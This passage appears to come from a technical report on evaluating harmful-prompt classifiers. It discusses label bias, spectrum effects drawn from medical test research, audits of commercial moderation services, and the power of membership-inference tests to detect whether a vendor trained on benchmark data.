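Alkhattab and Bokhary give a formula for the true sensitivity of a system whose verdicts depend on the disease only through what the human labels capture:

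true sensitivity = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*),

where *s* and *f* are the system's sensitivity and false-positive rate measured against the labels, and *h* is the share of true cases that the labels include. If annotators recognised only 70% of a set of disguised attacks, a classifier that scored 90% and 5% against their labels would really catch 0.9 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 64.5%. A rival that recognised the other 30% would receive false alarms for doing so.

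To avoid this bias, evaluators can base the test labels on information that the classifier didn't have. For prompt injections, they could run each attack on a test agent and record whether the agent obeyed, although failed attacks should still be labelled as attacks. Another approach is to use latent-class models, which treat the true label as unknown.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Agreement among the WildGuardMix annotators was between 0.50 and 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Aegis annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Agreement in ToxicChat's trial was 96%, partly because only 7% of the prompts were toxic. Two people who each marked 7% of them at random would agree about 87% of the time.

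Some of this disagreement is about policy, so adding annotators won't resolve it. The Aegis annotators could label an ambiguous conversation "Needs Caution", and did so for 148 of the 1,199 test items. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard on the Aegis data, a defensive one that treated this label as unsafe and a permissive one that treated it as safe. The defensive version had the higher F1 on the Aegis test set (0.85 to 0.76), but the permissive version had the higher F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset (0.77 to 0.68). The areas under their precision-recall curves were almost identical on both datasets, so the two versions ranked items about equally well and differed mainly in their threshold for calling an item unsafe.

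A vendor's own benchmark may favour its classifier because both follow the same policy. In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service had the highest F1 of seven systems on OpenAI's dataset, at 79%, and the lowest on ToxicChat, at 25%. Shared policy could explain this difference, but so could overlap between the service's training data and the test set. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their own definitions of harm may put other developers' models at a disadvantage on WildGuardMix.

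An evaluator choosing a classifier for a product should therefore write down that product's policy and have annotators apply it. If the policy leaves some cases open, the evaluator can score both classifiers twice, once counting the ambiguous items as harmful and once as benign, and match the classifiers' false-positive rates each time. If the ranking changes, the choice of classifier depends on a policy decision that the company has not yet made.

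## Does the ranking depend on which cases the benchmark contains?

Even with correct labels and no overlap with the training data, a benchmark can rank two classifiers in the wrong order for a particular customer. This happens when each classifier is better at detecting a different kind of harm, and the benchmark contains the two kinds in different proportions from the customer's traffic.

Suppose the running example has two kinds of harmful prompts. Overt prompts ask for something harmful in plain words, and disguised prompts hide the request in a story, a role-play or a code. If the catch rates differ slightly from before and both classifiers still flag 5% of benign prompts, the results might look like this.

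| | In-house detector | Closed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Catches of overt prompts | 85% | 98% |
| Catches of disguised prompts | 75% | 50% |
| Sensitivity if 80% of harmful prompts are overt | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sensitivity if 20% of harmful prompts are overt | 77.0% | 59.6% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average, such as 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50% = 88.4%. The closed classifier leads by 13 points on overt prompts and trails by 25 on disguised ones, so the two tie when the overt share *p* is 25/38, or about 66%, the solution to 13*p* = 25(1 − *p*). The ranking can change with the mix of prompts only because each classifier is better at one kind.

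McNemar's test gives no warning of this, because it asks only whether the lead would hold up on more prompts from the same mix.

### Spectrum bias and spectrum effects

The physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the medical version of the problem in 1978, observing that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). Later writers named this spectrum bias.

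A spectrum effect is a true difference in a test's accuracy between groups. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared patients with stomach complaints in Portugal and Mozambique, using a DNA test as the reference standard for infection with *Helicobacter pylori*. Pathologists examining stained tissue found the bacterium in 96.2% of infected Portuguese patients but only 66.3% of infected Mozambican patients, probably because the Mozambican patients carried fewer bacteria. Both figures can be right, but a hospital in Mozambique that relied on the Portuguese figure would have a biased estimate, because it would overstate the test's sensitivity for its own patients.

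Researchers don't all use the terms this way. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" throughout, because the variation is inherent in testing. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, speak of bias only when the likelihood ratio also changes. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how much the result should raise the odds of disease. In their data on cervical smear tests, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94% in routine screening, compared with 93% and 60% in referral clinics. The likelihood ratio was therefore 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the clinics. Part of the gap came from the readers' knowledge of each woman's history. When pathologists read the slides without it, sensitivity was 75% and specificity 92% in screening, compared with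 89% and 77% in the clinics.

### Clear cases and clear non-cases

Spectrum bias is a particular risk in two-gate studies, which recruit people known to have a disease and people known not to have it from separate sources. Pavlou and colleagues warn that such studies tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". They cite a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. For a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, tripling the ratio is equivalent to raising sensitivity to 92% at the same specificity.

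The inflation varies by test. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* reports a pooled sensitivity of 93.1% in two-gate studies and 83.2% in the others for one type of antibody test, but 95.0% and 94.3% for a second type. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material difference after leaving out four studies that had recruited separate controls.

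Many safety benchmarks also use a two-gate design, taking harmful prompts from a list such as AdvBench and benign ones from a collection of ordinary instructions such as Dolly. These benchmarks contain few of the prompts that are hard to classify in a real service, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses or a novelist describing a poisoning. They also let a classifier use a prompt's source as a clue to its label, a shortcut that leave-one-dataset-out testing is meant to expose.

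The choice of benign prompts can matter as much as the choice of harmful ones. Hu found that Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 34% of the benign prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous, but only 7% of the benign items in ToxiChat, a set of dialogues unrelated to ToxicChat. Two classifiers with matched false-positive rates on ordinary instructions may therefore have very different rates on prompts that only sound harmful.

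Removing borderline cases from a single source has a similar effect. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) compared their in-house antibody test with three commercial ones on 856 people from a random sample of a German county's residents. The reference standard was whether a person's blood could neutralise the virus. They then repeated the analysis without the 241 people whose neutralisation results were close to the cut-off.

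| Antibody test | Sensitivity, everyone | Sensitivity, clear cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| In-house | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Every test looked better on the clear cases, and the two Roche tests swapped ranks, although their confidence intervals overlap. The in-house test trailed the leader by less than 2 points on these cases, down from 8, so a laboratory that had validated it only on clear cases would have thought it nearly as good as the best commercial product.

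Benchmark builders often also remove ambiguous cases to avoid doubtful labels. Hu's version of ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, leaves out every statement that people rated 3 on a five-point toxicity scale. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the scores no longer measure performance on ambiguous statements.

A better design draws harmful and benign cases from the same population. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* simulated this using patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. Samples of patients with and without a clot, all drawn from that group, gave accuracy estimates similar to those from the full group. A company could likewise label a random sample of its own traffic, then test both classifiers on all the harmful messages in the sample and some of the benign ones. In medicine this design saves money because fewer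 patients need the test being evaluated. A company saves less because running a classifier is cheap and the main expense is labelling enough traffic to find rare harmful messages.

### Audits of commercial services

The ranking of commercial services changes with the kind of harm. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services between March and August 2024 on four English datasets of hateful and non-hateful text. One of the datasets, Civil Comments, consists of long reader comments in which the hate is mostly explicit. Another, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults.

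| Service | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged / missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 21.8% / 55.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% / 1.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% |

Perspective had the second-highest accuracy on Civil Comments, at 88%, and the lowest on SBIC, at 60%. Amazon's service came first on both, so changing the mix of the two datasets would not have changed the winner. But a customer choosing between Perspective and OpenAI would have picked Perspective based on Civil Comments and OpenAI based on SBIC.

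That reversal also appears in AUC, so the services' thresholds don't explain it. Perspective led OpenAI by 97% to 87% on Civil Comments and trailed by 74% to 81% on SBIC. Thresholds do matter on ToxiGen, which also contains mostly implicit hate. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements there and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Its AUC was 83%, the second highest, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements.

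The ranking can change even within one target group. For text about disabled people, Amazon led OpenAI by 96% to 83% on Civil Comments but trailed by 80% to 93% on ToxiGen. These figures are a variant of AUC, computed on an equal mix of items about the group and items drawn from the whole dataset.

To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often led the services to flag harmless text, and words such as "lucky" and "health" led them to miss hateful text. A classifier that relies on such words will do well on a benchmark full of slurs but badly on one full of implied hate.

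These results describe the services as they were in 2024. OpenAI's omni-moderation model, for example, came out after the tests.

### Is the classifier weak, or does it follow another policy?

A service can also miss a harm because its vendor never meant it to detect that kind. Of the four open guardrail models that Hu tested, ShieldGemma had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 3.8%, and the highest miss rate, at 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a test set with 14 categories. Hu left a seventh dataset, on everyday moral judgements, out of the guardrail comparison because none of the guardrails was built for that task.

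Suppose a vendor's policy covers 300 of a benchmark's 500 harmful prompts. The vendor's classifier catches 285 of those (95%) and 40 of the other 200 (20%), for an overall sensitivity of 65%. An in-house detector that catches 80% of both groups has a higher overall sensitivity, but its sensitivity is 15 points lower on the harms the vendor's policy covers. A customer who needs all 500 covered should still count the vendor classifier's 160 misses outside the policy. Those misses are a reason to add a second classifier for the uncovered harms, but they aren't evidence that the first performs badly on the harms it was meant to detect.

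Deciding what a policy covers takes judgement when the vendor's categories don't match the benchmark's. For each dataset, Hartmann and colleagues chose the best-fitting categories from each service and used the highest score among them. This gives every service a fair chance to flag an item, but it can increase false alarms because a high score in any chosen category is enough to flag the item.

Another mix that affects the choice is the proportion of harmful to benign messages. Hu compares models by their expected cost per message,

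cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of messages that are harmful and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With equal numbers of harmful and benign messages, Gemma-2-9B is a cheaper choice than gpt-4.1-mini, which misses more but raises fewer false alarms, once a miss costs about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. If only 5% of messages are harmful, a miss has to cost about 23 times as much.

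Even whether a model mostly over-flags or under-flags can depend on the prompt. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to pass it. Swapping the letters changed Gemma from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging on two of the three datasets in that test. An evaluator who uses a general-purpose model as the in-house detector should therefore settle on a prompt before measuring either error rate.

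### Spectrum bias or overlap?

A high score on a familiar public benchmark and a low one on new material looks like the result of overlap, but spectrum bias can produce exactly the same scores. In the example at the start of this section, the closed classifier scores 88.4% on a benchmark with mostly overt prompts and 59.6% on one with mostly disguised prompts, without having trained on either. Now suppose instead that it catches 59.6% of all unseen prompts, overt or disguised, and every prompt it has trained on. It would score 88.4% on the first benchmark if it had trained on a random 71.3% of the harmful prompts there:

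0.287 × 59.6% + 0.713 × 100% = 88.4%.

New prompts of the same kind can help distinguish the two explanations. On a new second benchmark with 100 overt prompts, the classifier should catch about 98 of them if spectrum bias explains the scores, and about 60 if overlap does. Comparing catch rates for overt prompts and other prompts within the old benchmark is less reliable, because if the vendor had copied mainly overt prompts, its classifier would also have a high catch rate on those and a low one on the rest.

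*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit of four commercial services, took Amazon's score of 92.2% on the Civil Comments data as a sign that the company had probably trained on it. The data are public, so this is possible. But the 2025 audit explains that its main tests on Civil Comments used only comments on which all annotators had agreed, and a good classifier could score highly on explicit, clear-cut hate without having seen it before.

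Perspective's result is just as ambiguous. Jigsaw, the Google unit that develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments. Perspective's AUC of 97% on that dataset matches the 97% to 99% that Jigsaw reports on its own held-out data, and Hartmann and colleagues mention the figures alongside a warning about data leakage. Civil Comments can't be easier for every classifier, because OpenAI's AUC was about 87% both there and on ToxiGen. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether Perspective gained from training on the test comments, from training on similar comments, or from using the same definition of toxicity, Jigsaw's, as the people who labelled the test comments.

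Hu could deal with overlap more directly because the developers of WildGuard and Aegis had documented training these guardrails on data related to the benchmarks of the same names. Hu reported those results separately. An evaluator can't do this for a closed classifier.

Spectrum bias also weakens the asymmetry argument, which is that an in-house win is credible despite overlap because overlap favours only the closed classifier. The mix of cases can favour either side, so an in-house win on a benchmark that is 20% overt doesn't show that the detector would win on traffic that is 80% overt.

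### Reweighting to the mix in use

If the evaluator knows the mix of cases in deployment, they can calculate each classifier's sensitivity separately for each kind of harm and average the results using the deployment shares. Suppose 30% of the harmful prompts in use are overt, but the benchmark has 400 overt and 100 disguised ones. The reweighted sensitivities are

in-house: 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 75% = 78.0%

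closed: 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 50% = 64.4%.

The closed classifier's lead of 5.4 points becomes a deficit of 13.6 points. Einhauser and colleagues applied the same principle when they weighted their results. They had tested nearly everyone with a positive result on an earlier antibody test but only about one in nine of the others, so they gave each person tested from the second group about nine times the weight.

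Reweighting makes the estimates less precise when the benchmark has few of the cases that matter most. The 100 disguised prompts now account for 70% of the result, so the margin of error for the closed classifier's sensitivity grows from about 2 percentage points to about 7. If the benchmark has no disguised prompts, reweighting cannot show how the classifiers would handle them.

The categories also have to capture what makes a case hard. A "disguised" prompt may be a simple role-play in the benchmark but a carefully built series of messages in use. Evaluators should not sort prompts by either classifier's scores, for the same reason that nobody could use the bacterial grades in Lunet and colleagues' data to reweight the Portuguese result for Mozambique. The number of bacteria probably explains the difference between the two countries, but the pathologists graded it from the same stained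 tissue in which they had looked for the infection, so they had no grade for the infections they missed.

Estimating the deployment mix from flagged messages leads to a similar error. The closed classifier flags 98% of overt harmful prompts and 50% of disguised ones, so if half of the harmful prompts in use are overt, 66% of the harmful prompts it flags will be overt. An evaluator who used 66% as the true share would conclude that the two classifiers were tied, when the in-house detector catches 80% of harmful prompts and the closed classifier 74%. Labeling a random sample of all traffic avoids this error, but if 1% of messages are harmful, people must read about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones. Attackers may also change the mix by switching to whatever gets through.

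When the mix of prompts in real traffic is unknown, the evaluator can report the point at which the ranking changes. Customers can then apply a claim such as "The closed classifier is better if more than 66% of harmful prompts are overt" to their own traffic. The evaluator should also reweight the benign prompts and then match the false-positive rates again, because rates that matched on the benchmark can differ under a new mix.

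Reweighting does not correct for overlap, because it uses the catch rates measured on the benchmark. If the closed classifier would catch only 85% of new overt prompts, but training on the test items raised its measured rate to 98%, the in-house detector would be at least as good on every mix, and the tie at 66% would be an artefact of that training.

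## Can overlap be detected from outside a closed classifier?

Overlap and spectrum bias can produce the same scores, so an evaluator would like direct evidence of whether the vendor trained on the test items. Most tests for this use membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular item was in its training data. Most of these tests need information that a closed classifier doesn't return, and the ones that can run on its labels alone may miss enough overlap to explain the classifier's whole lead.

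### What does each kind of test need?

The most direct test is to search the training data for the benchmark's items, which is how the Baszta developers found PL-Guard in their own data. Only the vendor can run this test on a closed classifier.

A second family of tests needs token likelihoods, the probabilities that a language model assigns to each successive token of a text. Training on a text raises them. Min-K%, one of the tests that Shihab and colleagues used, uses only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 5%. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, and a text from the training data contains fewer. The order test of Oren and colleagues (2024) compares the probability of a dataset's items in their published order with their probability in a random order. A model that never trained on the file should not assign a higher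 probability to the published order.

Many commercial language models return text without likelihoods, so newer tests estimate the same signal by sampling. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) prompt the model with the start of a document, sample several continuations, and measure how much of the true ending they reproduce. On Wikipedia passages, the best AUC for GPT-3.5 was only about 0.64. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test this way.

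*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) samples one word at a time, because long continuations soon drift away from the original text. Its test, SimMIA, gives the model the true text up to a certain word, samples the next word repeatedly, and measures how close in meaning the samples are to the true word. It then repeats the process with unseen text placed in front, which disrupts predictions more for passages the model trained on. On 32-word passages, a version that counted only exact matches had an average AUC of 0.78 across four open models, compared with 0.67 for Min-K%, even though Min-K% had access to the likelihoods.

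*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) refined this method and tested it on three commercial models. The method identified an average of 42% of the passages presumed to be in their training data, at a false-positive rate of 5%. If an evaluator could apply a test that accurate to 500 prompts, 100 of which the vendor had trained on, it would flag 42 of those 100 and 20 of the other 400, so about a third of the prompts it flagged would be false positives. The method's real accuracy may be lower, because the "seen" passages were about events in 2015 and 2016 and the "unseen" ones about events in 2025. The models may have predicted the older passages better partly because they had trained on other material about the same events.

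None of these tests can run on a service that returns only true or false. A harm score doesn't help either, because it is the probability of a label, not of the prompt's words. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes its setting as "label-only", but the model in that setting returns generated text. The tests could run on a closed general-purpose model that an evaluator prompts to act as a moderator, since it can also continue a passage. But they look for memory of a prompt's wording, and fine-tuning that taught the model only to predict labels may have left little of that.

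Performance comparison needs only the classifier's verdicts. ConStat, a method for language models, compares a model's benchmark score with its score on a matched benchmark, and uses other models to estimate how the two scores should be related. If several reference classifiers score 3 points lower on the second benchmark and the closed classifier scores 11 points lower, the extra 8 points suggest that its first score was inflated. This approach directly measures inflation, which matters more to a customer than the amount of overlap, but it requires a comparable benchmark that the vendor could not have trained on.

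| Test | Access it needs | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Search for copies | Training data | Short stock phrases that many texts share |
| Min-K% | Token likelihoods | Plain or formulaic wording |
| Order test | Likelihoods for long runs of items | Creators who sorted the items by topic |
| N-gram coverage, SimMIA | Generated text | Well-known passages and familiar subjects |
| Performance comparison | Verdicts on two matched benchmarks | A second benchmark that is harder for this classifier in particular |

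### How reliable are the tests that have more access?

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) checked three tests against 25 language models whose training data they knew. The models had up to 27 billion parameters. All three tests need token probabilities and judge a whole dataset at once. This is the idea behind dataset inference, since weak signals from hundreds of items can add up to strong evidence.

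LLM Dataset Inference computes several likelihood measures for the suspect items and for a reference set that the model has certainly not seen. It learns how to combine them on part of the data, then tests on the rest whether the suspect items look more familiar to the model on average. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases without such a reference set. It trains a small generator on some of the suspect texts and uses it to write artificial endings for the others. If the model trained on the real texts, its likelihoods should help to tell real endings from artificial ones, beyond what the wording alone reveals.

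The third test, CoDeC, places one item from the dataset before another and checks whether this raises or lowers the model's confidence in the second. The added item usually raises confidence when the dataset is unfamiliar, because it shows the format and vocabulary. It raises confidence less, or lowers it, if the model has memorised the dataset. CoDeC's score is the share of items for which confidence falls.

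Only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct, or 60%. Adding up the paper's separate results gives the following totals.

| Test | Pythia models, samples of pretraining data | OLMo 2 models, question sets | Medical and Polish models | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not run | 25 of 47 |
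| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. Half of the 32 Pythia cases involved training data, so always answering "not trained" would have got 16 right, as many as CoDeC and more than Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 of 15 right on OLMo 2, mostly by answering "not trained" about material the models had not seen. It detected GSM8K, the one question set the models had trained on, in only one of three models.

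LLM Dataset Inference did best, but its false positives suggest that the choice of reference set matters. It flagged all three OLMo 2 models as having trained on the training splits of two other question sets, MMLU and DROP, when none of them had. The reference sets were those benchmarks' own test splits. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits differed in difficulty, style or construction, and that the method detected this difference instead of any exposure. It also missed a medical question set, MedQA, in all seven models that had trained on it.

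Post-Hoc Dataset Inference also worked poorly on small datasets. With 2,000 documents per dataset, its generator was too weak to write convincing endings, so real and artificial texts were easy to tell apart whether or not the model had trained on them. With a generator trained on nearly all the available data, the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The 500 harmful prompts in the running example would be a much smaller sample than those 2,000 documents.

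Exposure to test questions can also leave a trace too faint for the tests to detect. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of test questions. All four then did better on the English originals of MMLU, with Mistral's accuracy rising from 57.7% to 69.0%. But Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, did no better than chance at identifying the MMLU questions the models had trained on. Separately, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions. Paraphrased questions left about 70% as strong a signal as exact copies, and questions with their words shuffled about 44%. Training on the answers alone left no signal that they could distinguish from ordinary drift. The comparison between paraphrases and exact copies is rough because the training data contained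 fewer paraphrases.

Later training can make overlap harder to detect while much of the unfair advantage remains. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes models that were trained on test questions and then briefly trained with reinforcement learning on clean material. Most detection methods became less accurate after the second stage, but one such model still scored 45.6% on average, compared with 40.5% for a version that had never trained on the test questions. A vendor that keeps updating its classifier could unintentionally weaken the signals in the same way.

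### Which tests can run on labels alone?

The crudest test treats every correct verdict as a sign of exposure. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack and use it as a baseline. On an equal mix of seen and unseen items, the share it classifies correctly is

1/2 + (accuracy on seen items − accuracy on unseen items) / 2.

If the closed classifier catches every harmful prompt it trained on and 80% of the others, the gap attack is right 60% of the time. But the attack also labels 80% of the unseen prompts as seen. It can't help explain the closed classifier's lead, because it treats the catches that make up that lead as evidence that the prompts were seen.

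Choquette-Choo and colleagues improved on it by measuring how stable a verdict is under small changes to the input. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, such as the probes described at the start of this report. Such a classifier flags an input *x* when *w · x + b* is above zero, and the distance from *x* to the boundary between the two labels is

|*w · x + b*| / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. The distance therefore carries the same information as the hidden score. An evaluator can estimate it from labels alone by altering the input until the verdict changes. Models tend to be more confident about items they trained on, so those items should lie further from the boundary and survive larger changes.

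The method worked well in their experiments. They shifted and rotated images, added random noise to tabular data, and searched for the smallest change that would flip each label. On the tabular data, a version using 10,000 queries came within 4 percentage points of attacks that used the model's confidence scores. Defences that blurred or distorted those scores had little effect on it, so evidence of exposure may still be detectable when a vendor hides its scores.

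However, the models in those experiments had trained on at most 30,000 items, and often far fewer, and they fitted their training data much better than new data. Every attack became less accurate as the training set grew, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro trained on 464,092 examples. Text is also harder to alter gradually than an image. An evaluator could swap in synonyms or change the punctuation, but Zhu and Yang warn that changes to individual tokens may be too coarse to reveal the small differences that training leaves in large pretrained models. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and find few of the training items when the false-positive rate is low. Testing 100 variants of each of 500 prompts would take 50,000 calls to the service.

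When the stability test is applied to a safety classifier, blatant prompts would be the main cause of false positives. A plain request for bomb-making instructions remains harmful under almost any rewording, so a competent classifier will keep flagging it whether or not it trained on the original. The test is informative only if the evaluator can compare the benchmark's prompts with equally blatant ones that the vendor never had.

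Consistency across languages has the same weakness. Abbas and colleagues asked their models each question in English, Arabic and French and recorded how often all three answers agreed. Agreement rose with exposure in most models, though Mistral's rose only modestly despite its large gain in accuracy. The researchers present the measure as a diagnostic, not proof of exposure. It would be even less conclusive for a classifier with only two labels. One that is right 90% of the time in each language, with independent errors, assigns the same label in all three 73% of the time without training on any of the benchmark.

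#### Comparing the closed classifier with reference models

Dataset inference can also work without likelihoods. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) take several reference models that have not trained on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They then check whether the suspect model more closely resembles the originals or the copies on items where the two groups respond differently.

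The comparison is necessary because models often match a dataset's answers by chance. Before GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on one public set of instructions, its replies closely matched the reference answers for 620 of 9,157 items in four categories. After it was fine-tuned on the dataset, its replies matched for 1,490. In one category, information retrieval, matches rose only from 263 to 290, so someone who counted them without a baseline could easily have accused a developer of training on the dataset when it had not.

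Zhou and colleagues report very high accuracy for the full method, but it became unreliable when the suspect model had trained on less than half of the dataset. The running example's breakdown point of 40% falls in that range.

An evaluator could adapt the method by fine-tuning several safety classifiers with and without the benchmark. But labels carry much less information than the replies Zhou and colleagues compared. Two long replies that share unusual phrasing probably have a common source, whereas two classifiers that flag the same harmful prompt may both be right. Since the classifiers trained on the benchmark would mostly give the correct label, any accurate closed classifier would resemble them.

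#### Agreement with known label errors

A benchmark's labelling errors can help separate a classifier's accuracy from its exposure to the test set. If annotators labelled a harmless prompt as harmful, a good classifier that never saw the label should allow the prompt, while one that memorised the label should flag it.

Suppose that careful rechecking finds 20 such errors, and that an unexposed classifier would flag 30% of them because they look slightly suspicious. The evaluator decides to treat 10 or more flags as evidence of overlap, which an unexposed classifier would reach about 5% of the time. If the vendor trained on a random 40% of the benchmark and its classifier memorised the labels, the expected share of flags is

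0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 100% = 58%,

and the test detects the overlap 83% of the time. At 20% overlap, it does so only 37% of the time.

The test's weak point is its assumption that an unexposed classifier would flag 30% of the mislabelled prompts. Annotators and classifiers can make the same mistakes for the same reasons, such as reacting to a violent word in an innocent sentence. If the true rate were 60%, an unexposed classifier would reach 10 flags, and be wrongly judged exposed, 87% of the time. The in-house detector gives a partial check, because its developers know that it did not train on the labels. If it repeats 12 of the 20 errors, then 12 repeats by the closed classifier are not evidence of exposure. But the closed classifier may share biases with the annotators that the in-house detector lacks, especially if a related model helped to label the benchmark. The labels in RealToxicityPrompts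 all come from Perspective, so if Perspective were the classifier under suspicion, the test could not show whether it had trained on the labels or only produced them.

A negative result is not conclusive either, because a memorised label doesn't always override what a classifier has learned from similar prompts. The evaluator also has to look for errors without consulting either classifier's outputs, to avoid the bias of discrepant analysis.

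#### Marks planted before release

A benchmark's creators can avoid the problem of shared mistakes by planting random labels, which a classifier can't reliably match without having seen them. For example, they might add 20 ambiguous prompts to the published file, label each one harmful or benign by coin toss, and exclude them from the official score. An unexposed classifier would have an even chance of matching each label, however it judged the prompts, and would match 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A classifier that had memorised the file would match nearly all of them.

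The creators know the false-positive rate in advance because they tossed the coins, so they don't need a reference classifier or unseen prompts. The test can still miss overlap if a vendor relabels the prompts under its own policy, discards ambiguous examples or copies only part of the file, or if the classifier doesn't memorise the labels it trains on. Shihab and colleagues exclude watermark evidence from their limits on what audits can detect, since an output that an unexposed model would never produce can be enough to show exposure. Another drawback is that nobody can add marks to the copies of AdvBench or ToxicChat that vendors may have downloaded years ago.

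### How much overlap could an audit miss?

An audit may find no evidence of overlap because there is none or because the test was too weak to detect it. Shihab and colleagues developed a theory of audit power to tell these cases apart. Power is the probability that a test detects overlap of a given size.

As in the mixture formula, *c* is the share of test items that were in the training data. The test gives each item a score, such as the share of reworded versions that keep the same verdict. Scores have one distribution for unseen items and another for seen ones. The efficacy *e* of the test measures how far apart these are:

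*e* = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation for unseen items.

If *e* is zero, exposure doesn't change the average score, so averaging over more items won't help detect it. If training on a prompt changes nothing the service returns, no test of its outputs can reveal the exposure. Such exposure also doesn't distort the comparison, because it adds no catches.

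Suppose that the evaluator tests *m* items and compares their average score with the known average for unseen items. Overlap moves the average by *c* × *e* standard deviations, and the standard error of the average is 1/√*m* standard deviations. Overlap therefore moves the result by *c* × *e* × √*m* standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a result 1.645 standard errors above the expected value. To get there 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.841 standard errors larger, or 2.486 in total. The smallest overlap that the audit can reliably detect is therefore

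*c* ≈ 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*).

For the 500 harmful prompts in the running example, a weak test with an efficacy of 0.2 gives

2.486 / (0.2 × √500) = 56%.

This is above the breakdown point of 40%, so the audit could easily miss enough overlap to cancel the closed classifier's lead. Its power to detect 40% overlap is about 56%, so it would miss overlap of that size about 44% of the time. If the evaluator had initially thought no overlap and 40% overlap were equally likely, a negative result would lower the probability of 40% overlap only from 50% to 32%.

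The result depends heavily on the test's efficacy, which an outsider can't measure on a closed classifier, so the figure of 0.2 is an illustration. Shihab and colleagues' likelihood tests had an efficacy of about 0.74 for exact copies and 0.34 for shuffled ones in their first experiments with deliberate exposure.

| Efficacy of the test | Smallest overlap detectable with 500 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 40% overlap |
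|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Not detectable, even at 100% | 3,863 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 966 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 155 |
| 1.0 | 11% | 39 |

If the vendor had added only prompts that its classifier previously missed, an 8% overlap would be enough to cancel the lead. Detecting that overlap with an efficacy of 0.2 would take about 24,000 prompts, more than most safety benchmarks contain.

The last figure in the table is not very reliable, because the formula works poorly for small audits. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine audits of small language models with 20% overlap, where it gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for 80% power. The actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. In the eight audits where they could estimate the number of items needed, the formula typically gave about 60% of that number. It can also overestimate. In an earlier trial, it gave 190 items, and the power was 99%.

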